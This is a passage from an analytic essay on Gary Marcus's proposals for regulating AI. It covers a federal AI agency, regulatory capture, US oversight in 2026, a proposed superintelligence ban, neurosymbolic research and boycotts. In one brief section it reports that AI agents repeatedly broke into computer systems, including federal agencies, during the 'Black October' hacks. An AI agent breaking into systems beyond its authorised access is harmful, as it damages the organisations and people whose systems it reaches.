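In the book, Marcus calls a lasting and powerful AI agency "the single best thing that Congress could do", a line Hendrix read back to him in 2024. He drew on the Georgetown scholar Mark MacCarthy, who had proposed one regulator for digital industries in general, but Marcus's agency would specialise in AI.

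The first reason is speed. Durbin told the 2023 hearing that the founders had designed the Senate to "slow things down", and he doubted that Congress could respond to AI quickly or expertly enough. He then asked Marcus which existing agency could. Marcus answered that several could help, including the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. But he thought the country probably needed a "Cabinet-level organization", a phrase that The Spokesman-Review's *Lawmakers suggest agency to supervise artificial intelligence* also reported. He said that there were many risks and too much to keep up with, and that someone had to coordinate the work.

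Marcus later retold this exchange to Hendrix, admitting that he was putting words in Durbin's mouth. In his version, Durbin said the Senate could not pass a new law each time a new model differs from the last, as GPT-6 might from GPT-5. Marcus added that nobody expects senators to study the trial data for the weight-loss drug Wegovy, because the FDA employs people who can.

He also argued that existing agencies cover AI only in part. He praised Lina Khan, then head of the FTC, for using its powers against fraud, but said that much of what AI does falls outside those powers. He argued that ten people in ten agencies who each give AI a little attention cannot match a staff that works on it full time. That staff could also identify useful products. Marcus expects hucksters to sell schools educational software that doesn't work, and he would like someone to notice if a good program comes along.

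These arguments support having experts regulate AI, but not all of them require a new agency. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, told the senators that existing regulators could already act in their own fields and that the country should not delay action on present risks. She wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest for the riskiest uses. Senator Christopher Coons replied that existing regulators lacked money and legal powers, but Congress could provide both without creating a new agency. Marcus's point about coordination is harder to answer, because one model can screen job applicants, give medical advice and write code for criminals, and no existing regulator is responsible for the model itself.

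An agency may also be less nimble than Marcus hopes. The FDA's target for reviewing an ordinary new drug is ten months, and it judges each drug for a particular condition at a particular dose. A general-purpose model has no defined list of uses to review. Agencies also have less room to improvise since June 2024, when the Supreme Court ended its practice of deferring to their reasonable readings of unclear laws. Congress would therefore have to give an AI agency clear powers over technology that does not yet exist.

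Marcus was optimistic at first. Senators Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker supported an agency at the hearing, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A month later, in *Two Models of AI Oversight*, Marcus (2023) called his appearance "in many ways, the highlight of my career", though he added that the effort had not yet succeeded. In September 2024 he told Hendrix that he did not expect Congress to create the agency any time soon. After Donald Trump's election that November, he told the Seattle audience that it "seems unlikely" that any of his proposals would pass in the near term.

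### Capture, cost and small firms

Marcus's own account of Washington gives a reason to doubt his proposal for an AI agency. *We can't trust the fox to guard the henhouse*, from spring 2024, describes a White House meeting and a closed Senate forum at which officials treated technology executives like rock stars and largely left out independent scientists. A new federal advisory board then included many of the same executives. A well-connected friend told Marcus that everyone in Washington who planned to leave after the election wanted to join an AI company. An AI agency would employ the people those companies most want to hire, so the risk of regulatory capture would be greater there than in most of the government.

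At the 2023 hearing, Altman proposed an agency to license powerful models, and Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to run it. Altman said he loved his current job, but that OpenAI would be happy to recommend people.

Aviation regulators can be captured too. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees carry out much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. But the case also supports Marcus's call for layers of oversight, because a captured agency is less dangerous when other bodies can examine the same product and act on what they find. After the second crash, Chinese and European regulators grounded the plane before the FAA did.

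Marcus's main safeguard against regulatory capture is to have independent scientists help make policy and test products. That will work only if the law gives them access, because a company that invites its examiners can stop inviting those who criticize it. Independence from industry also does not guarantee independence from politicians, since the president would choose the head of a cabinet-level agency and could dismiss that person.

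In his Washington Free Beacon review, Rosen favours leaving AI oversight to industry associations. He says their guidelines can be both independent and enforceable, and would serve developers and users better than those of national or international bodies. American finance offers a way to test these claims.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that oversees stockbrokers. In summer 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI, and Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. But *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) points out that FINRA enforces federal laws as well as industry standards, and that a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The paper also cites Better Markets, a group that campaigns for financial regulation,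 which found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that legal authority and supervision. The precedent therefore supports adding Rosen's association to a public regulator, but gives little support for replacing the regulator with it.

Marcus conceded to Hendrix that an AI agency would intrude on the territory of many existing agencies and take a lot of work to set up. He compared it to the creation of the Department of Homeland Security, which combined 22 agencies after the attacks of September 2001, and said that many people had not enjoyed the process.

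A safety case would burden small firms more than large ones, which can spread the cost over millions of customers. Altman suggested to Senator Jon Ossoff that licensing should apply only to the most powerful systems. The law could define these by the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but becomes a worse guide to capability as methods improve. Altman preferred to define them by capability itself, for example whether a model can manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Either rule would spare most start-ups and university researchers, but would also miss some of the harms in Marcus's book, since a fraudster can clone a voice with a modest program.

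Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has answered complaints about regulation by pointing out that American sandwich shops are more heavily regulated than AI companies. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks safety rules must crush small businesses, since sandwich shops are plentiful even though inspectors can close dirty ones. The comparison is less helpful for working out how to regulate AI. A health inspector can check a refrigerator's temperature, but no comparable test can establish that a general-purpose model is safe.

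### American oversight in late 2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration improvised versions of two of Marcus's layers without a new law. An executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, but it ruled out a licensing requirement. Then, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports one view that these actions amount to licensing in practice.

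The episode shows that officials can act quickly without a dedicated agency, which weakens one part of Marcus's case. It also strengthens another part, because the administration relied on powers meant for a different purpose and settled both disputes through informal negotiations, so other developers had no published rule setting out what would satisfy it. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this approach "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than laws or ordinary rulemaking. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the voluntary framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

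States have set up more of the permanent oversight. California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois will soon make them hire independent auditors, and California will soon designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks. These laws come close to the audits and monitoring that Marcus wants, but state officials depend on companies to report their own incidents, and auditors have a reason to please the developers who pay them.

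Other layers of oversight are weaker or missing. Outside scientists can examine leading models before release, but usually only with the developer's consent. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, signed agreements in August 2024 that let a government institute test their new models. No federal law requires a developer to justify a model to independent reviewers before releasing it, and there is no dedicated AI agency. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, similar to an idea Coons raised at the 2023 hearing for a body like the UN's climate panel that would give governments a shared scientific baseline. However, the panel cannot inspect a model or stop its release.

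The debate in Congress is partly over who should bear the burden of proof. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating there. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under Marcus's safety case, the company would have to persuade the reviewers, and an uncertain result would keep the model off the market. Anthropic's draft would also let evaluators work without a licence and would override some state laws, which could remove existing checks. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, and that Anthropic promised to revise its wording on state laws.

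A month before the leak, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* for saying that no regulation was needed, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of their rival Meta, reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

On 2 December Ramzanali and Lenhart called on Congress to create a new expert agency. Their argument resembles Marcus's, but they want the agency to cover more than AI. They say the government has built up "regulatory debt" by applying old laws to new technologies, much as programmers create later problems with hasty fixes. AI companies depend on data brokers, cloud computing, search engines and app stores, which Congress never properly regulated. The proposed agency would enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection,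 making it closer to MacCarthy's digital regulator than to Marcus's AI agency. It would address more of the companies' power, but it would also disrupt more existing agencies and give more companies a reason to lobby against it.

### Marcus on a ban and a pause

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and Marcus had to decide how much regulation he would support beyond an agency. According to a post that Marcus quoted, the bill would pause AI development in the United States, ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance, and punish violators with 20 years in prison.

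Marcus (2026) opposed the bill the same day in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. He thought a permanent ban by one country was too broad and would leave the United States behind. It is also difficult to decide whether a system has reached human level, and he feared that authoritarians would exploit the uncertainty. He objected that the bill focused on hypothetical future risks and ignored present ones, a complaint he had also made about technology executives in the book.

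Marcus accepted that the country might need a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, until researchers had better ideas about how to regulate AI and make it follow human values. He had already signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He also repeated that the country "certainly" needed an AI agency.

Marcus preferred wording by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. Aguirre would let work continue on narrow tools and on systems well below the frontier. Developers could build more capable and autonomous systems only after demonstrating "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they had sufficient control. Marcus liked this condition because companies could meet it through research, whereas only another act of Congress could lift the ban.

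Aguirre's wording would require developers to make the safety case before development rather than before release. In practice, this may be closer to a ban than Marcus suggests. Marcus has long argued that nobody knows how to make large language models reliable, and if he is right, no developer could give high assurance about a more powerful one. The pause would then last until someone found a different method. The condition also depends on a capable independent authority, which the United States does not have.

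Marcus's public warnings grew stronger that autumn. On 29 September technology executives met Trump, who said the United States could not afford to lose its lead over China. Marcus discussed the meeting the same day in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). Moriarty's *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026) reports that he told Fox Business on 5 October that AI would lead to deaths and that the White House's safety frameworks were insufficient.

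New York's City Council scheduled a hearing on AI for that day after AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, repeatedly broke into computer systems, including those of several federal agencies. Chen (2026) reported in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that the council expected representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. It also invited whistleblowers who had worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Council Speaker Julie Menin credited whistleblowers with alerting the world to the dangers of AI. Because these whistleblowers have left the companies, they can tell legislators what they saw there but can't inspect newer models.

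## Public research, incentives, AI literacy and boycotts

Marcus told Hendrix that a few of his demands are meant to produce better AI as well as restrain existing systems. The most direct is that governments should fund kinds of AI that industry neglects.

### The river-crossing puzzle

A children's puzzle illustrates the technical argument for public funding. A traveller must get a goat and a cabbage across a river by boat without leaving the two alone together. Marcus says chatbots solved it because versions of the puzzle are all over the internet, and so in their training data. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter then sent him a trivial version, in which a man and a woman with a boat need to cross a river. The chatbot proposed that the man row over, leave the boat, swim back, somehow recover the boat and fetch the woman. Marcus's ten-year-old daughter answered that the two could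 cross in the boat together.

Marcus thinks the model produced something that resembled the answers to other river puzzles. He told Hoffmann that language models approximate how people use language, so they do well on problems close to their training examples and fail on problems less like them. He borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate reasoning (System 2), and thinks language models have only the first.

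Marcus explains hallucinations similarly. Galactica, a chatbot that Meta released shortly before ChatGPT, generated a story that Elon Musk had died in a car collision in March 2018. Musk has posted online almost every day since. A system that could reason from known facts would have checked the story against those posts and rejected it.

Marcus therefore favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, logic or stored facts. Neural networks learn well from large amounts of data but reason poorly, while the older symbolic programs have the opposite strengths.

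Marcus blames financial incentives for the neglect of this approach. Venture capitalists earn fees on the sums they invest, so a plausible billion-dollar plan pays them well even if it fails. He estimated in 2024 that scaling had received about $50 billion in two years and drawn in most of the talent. He compared the field to biology in the 1920s, when researchers were looking for a protein that carries heredity, before DNA was found to be the carrier. He was willing to bet that by 2029 people would ask what the industry had been thinking.

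Public funding would support researchers whom investors ignore, as it has in medicine and aviation. It could not match private spending, since the US National Science Foundation's budget for all fields of science was about $9 billion in 2024. But some alternatives are cheap to test. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes an experiment at Tufts University on a robotic version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack one piece at a time. A neurosymbolic system succeeded in 95 percent of attempts with three blocks, compared with 34 percent for the best purely neural model. With a fourth block, which none of the systems had seen in training, the neurosymbolic system succeeded 78 percent of the time and the neural models failed every time. The neurosymbolic system also used nearly a hundred times less energy. Marcus acknowledges that its designers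 built it for this kind of task, so the result is weak evidence about general-purpose systems.

### Reasoning and hallucination since 2024

Marcus told Hendrix in September 2024 that nothing had significantly solved the problems of reasoning or hallucination since OpenAI trained GPT-4 in August 2022. Also in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

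Marcus's claims about AI reasoning are now badly out of date. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers of new mathematical results, and its models had spent an average of three hours on each, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. In physics, Chandra and colleagues (October 2026) report in *TheoPhysEval* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations. Some of its answers looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained errors.

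ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, puts a model in unfamiliar environments that humans can solve. The best models scored under 1 percent in March 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, by November Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3 percent on the standard setup, and Astra had reached 100 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

These results bear on the river-crossing argument because no model could have copied a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from its training data. Earlier evidence was easier to dispute. In 2022 Scott Alexander pointed out in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that newer models had quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. Marcus replied that models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly but that the underlying problem remained. His reply was reasonable when developers could train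 on the puzzles he published, but it is much less convincing for problems that nobody had solved.

More of his claim about hallucination remains true, although he overstated it. He told Hendrix that chatbots could not check Wikipedia, but Microsoft's chatbot had been able to search the web since February 2023. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5, when it could search, was about 45 percent less likely than the earlier GPT-4o to make a factual error in an answer. That still leaves many errors, and a patient who cannot tell which answers are wrong has to check all of them.

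### Code, tools and proof checkers

In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), Marcus replied that the recent successes vindicate the hybrids he has wanted for decades. OpenAI's Code Interpreter, introduced in 2023, lets a language model write a short program, which an ordinary computer runs according to exact rules. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, also calls this combination neurosymbolic. Marcus pointed to results from xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which did far better on a difficult exam when it could use such tools.

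In April 2026 Marcus applied the same argument to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Its leaked source code contained a 3,167-line component made up largely of if-then rules, with 486 branch points. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he concluded that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling, and that investors should take note.

His argument is clearest for mathematics. The proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones, so a model can test a step and try another if it fails, without a human judging each attempt. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that Alpöge had guided Claude for months. The work also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics.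 Biology and business have nothing similar. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which did not lead to much outside chess. He was more cautious about OpenAI's 722 papers, writing in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026) that they might be a step toward AGI or just a clever use of Lean, and that OpenAI had disclosed too little to tell.

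Marcus is right that these tools matter, but they do not explain everything. Lean can check a proof, but the model and the mathematician still have to find it. Physicists have no library comparable to mathlib, yet Astra solved nearly all of their problems. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 percent to 79 percent on the standard setup, so custom software around the model cannot explain the increase.

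Marcus's definition of neurosymbolic AI also creates a problem for his argument for public funding. If a chatbot with Code Interpreter counts as neurosymbolic, OpenAI was already building hybrids in 2023, a year before Marcus told Hendrix that big companies did not necessarily want to build them. In that case, private investors were already paying for part of the research he wanted governments to fund.

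There is still a narrower case for public money. Hundreds of people built mathlib over several years, and any company can now use it. Governments could fund similar resources for medicine or engineering, where checking is harder and any single company benefits less. Combining the two traditions is technically difficult, though, and the computer scientist William Regli told Scientific American that it is like designing a "two-headed beast". The same article cites Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that methods built on growing computing power have repeatedly beaten those that rely on human knowledge.

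### Regulation if the models are capable

According to an AFP profile from May 2025, published in The Star as *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), Marcus still thought generative AI was too flawed to be transformative. The results of 2026 contradicted that view, but most of his case for regulation does not depend on it.

Marcus's demand for public research into alternatives depends most on his view that current generative AI works poorly, since there is less reason to replace a method that works. Capable models do not affect the claims of unpaid artists and deepfake victims, and they strengthen the case for testing before release, because criminals can do more damage with a model that is better at finding security flaws.

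Marcus's list of harms has moved in this direction. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (2026), he added the wave of hacks that some people called "Black October" and quoted Jason Clinton of Anthropic, who told security chiefs to ask their boards for help and expected the worst to last about 18 months. Marcus still says the trouble with AI is that it is unreliable, not that it is "too smart". But unreliability does more harm as systems gain abilities and access. An agent with a hospital's passwords could shut down the hospital's computers by making the kind of strange mistake that would only be a nuisance in a conversation with a chatbot.

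### Tax incentives, AI literacy and a basic income

Marcus's proposal for tax incentives is brief. He told Hendrix that if the tax system rewarded "pro-social" AI, companies might change what they build. Deciding what qualifies would be difficult. American law already gives drug companies a tax credit for testing treatments for rare diseases, defined mainly as those affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans. There is no such boundary for a general-purpose model, which can write both lesson plans and phishing emails. A credit for something specific, such as licensing training data or paying for an outside audit, would be easier to administer. It would also need to be payable in cash to influence a company like OpenAI, which had no profits to tax.

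AI literacy means teaching people what these systems can do and where they fail. Publishers Weekly repeats an example from the book in which ChatGPT gave Marcus the answer that one kilogram of bricks weighs the same as two kilograms of feathers. A reader who knows that models can wrongly repeat the answer to a familiar riddle, in which the weights are equal, would be more likely to catch the mistake. Such knowledge makes people harder to fool and might make them demand better products, but it cannot help a job applicant whom an employer's software has rejected.

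AI literacy is also the demand that companies find easiest to accept. In July 2025 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a $23 million programme with an American teachers' union to train teachers in AI. Training that the sellers fund could easily teach people more about how to use the products than about when to avoid them.

According to Publishers Weekly, Marcus argues that the federal government should consider universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of work, because AI will probably make some jobs obsolete. Jewell called the idea a dream for people who fantasise about a "post-labor economy". At $1,000 a month for each adult, it would cost the United States roughly $3 trillion a year. It would not make AI safer, and unless AI companies funded it, taxpayers would pay a cost that Marcus thinks those companies should bear.

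The proposal also assumes that AI can do people's jobs, which is somewhat at odds with the claim that AI is too unreliable to be useful. However, an employer might replace workers with a bad system to save money. Marcus wrote in October 2026 that AI had so far affected employment less than some people expected.

### Two boycotts with different aims

Kirkus Reviews summarised the book's politics by saying that firm regulation "can only come through public pressure". In the epilogue, Marcus wants voters to treat technology policy as seriously as immigration or the economy, so that legislators have a reason to resist lobbyists. He also asks people to boycott generative AI companies that do not pay or protect the artists and writers whose work they use.

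The boycott is meant to work through investors, because AI companies' valuations depend on expected growth. Marcus told Hendrix that if everybody stopped using generative AI for six months, many companies would do better. He said he did not use it himself and that people could wait for a better product, as they might wait for cars with seat belts and airbags. He doubted that enough people would join.

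The history of seat belts supports campaigning more than boycotting. Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* helped create public pressure, Congress passed a safety law in 1966, and federal rules then required belts in new cars. American buyers had not forced the change by refusing to drive cars without belts. The 2023 Hollywood writers' strike is a better precedent for boycotts, although it involved withholding labor. The writers struck for 148 days and won limits on studios' use of AI, but the studios could not easily do without them.

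On 9 September 2026 Marcus called for a boycott again, for different reasons. *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026) accuses the leading laboratories of knowingly doing something irreversible and dangerous without public consent. He cited a post by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Marcus considers extinction unlikely but fears engineered diseases, wars escalated by disinformation and attacks on critical infrastructure. He wrote that he had lost faith in the government and so leaned towards a boycott as a last resort. He answered the objection that China would carry on regardless by saying that the United States should make a deal with it.

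A company could meet many of the 2024 boycott's demands by buying licences and reducing discrimination. The new boycott, like the pause Marcus supports, could end only when someone builds AI that people can trust. He suggests making determinism the central aim, so that a system behaves the same way every time. But a deterministic system can be consistently wrong. The flight-control software that contributed to the 737 MAX crashes followed fixed rules and pushed the planes' noses down when a sensor gave it false readings.

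### Measured effects and public opinion

Nobody appears to have measured any effect of Marcus's September call. The nearest evidence comes from QuitGPT, a youth-led campaign that *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) links to concern about OpenAI's power and influence. By June, the campaign said 700,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). This self-reported figure doesn't show how many people actually cancelled.

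ChatGPT's share of the AI assistant market fell from more than half at the start of the year to 46.4 percent by 31 May, Pearl (2026) reported in *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half*. The Ukrainian news agency UNN attributed the fall partly to QuitGPT and partly to OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, and reported that use of Claude had grown by 640 percent. But ChatGPT still had more than a billion monthly users, and people were also moving to Google's Gemini, according to Hale (2026) in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*. People who switched to Claude or Gemini reduced OpenAI's market share but were still using generative AI.

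Spending data suggest that even a small boycott by paying customers could hurt AI providers. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) describes a study of card payments by 174 million American consumers. In April 2026, 2.9 percent of them paid for a major AI service, which would be about five million people. However, the four providers studied kept only 20 to 45 percent of subscribers from one year to the next, so a boycott would be hard to distinguish from ordinary turnover. Many customers switch when a better model comes out, and they are more loyal to AI in general than to any one provider.

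Avoiding AI altogether is harder. When Marcus presented the idea in Seattle, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang pointed out that Microsoft had put AI even into Notepad and Paint, GeekWire reported. The technologist Anil Dash, quoted by Willison (2025), agreed with most criticisms of AI but noted that chatbots topped the app charts because individuals chose to download them. He thought scathing criticism had done nothing to slow adoption.

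Jewell doubts that people used to piracy will rally to defend intellectual property, and adds that moralising about it may backfire. He also asks how often anyone mentioned the dangers of AI in the 2024 presidential campaign.

Polls show that the public cares about AI. In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about its growing role in daily life, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Gallup found that year that 80 percent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. By June 2026, public opinion of AI was worsening as ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026).

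Telling a pollster that AI needs rules, however, is easier than giving up a useful product. Jewell's doubt is most persuasive on artists' pay, the issue he chose, since QuitGPT grew out of anger about political donations and military contracts instead. It applies less to Marcus's 2026 boycott, which appeals to people's own safety. Someone who pirates films may still object when an AI agent hacks a hospital, and can write to a senator about it without giving up ChatGPT.
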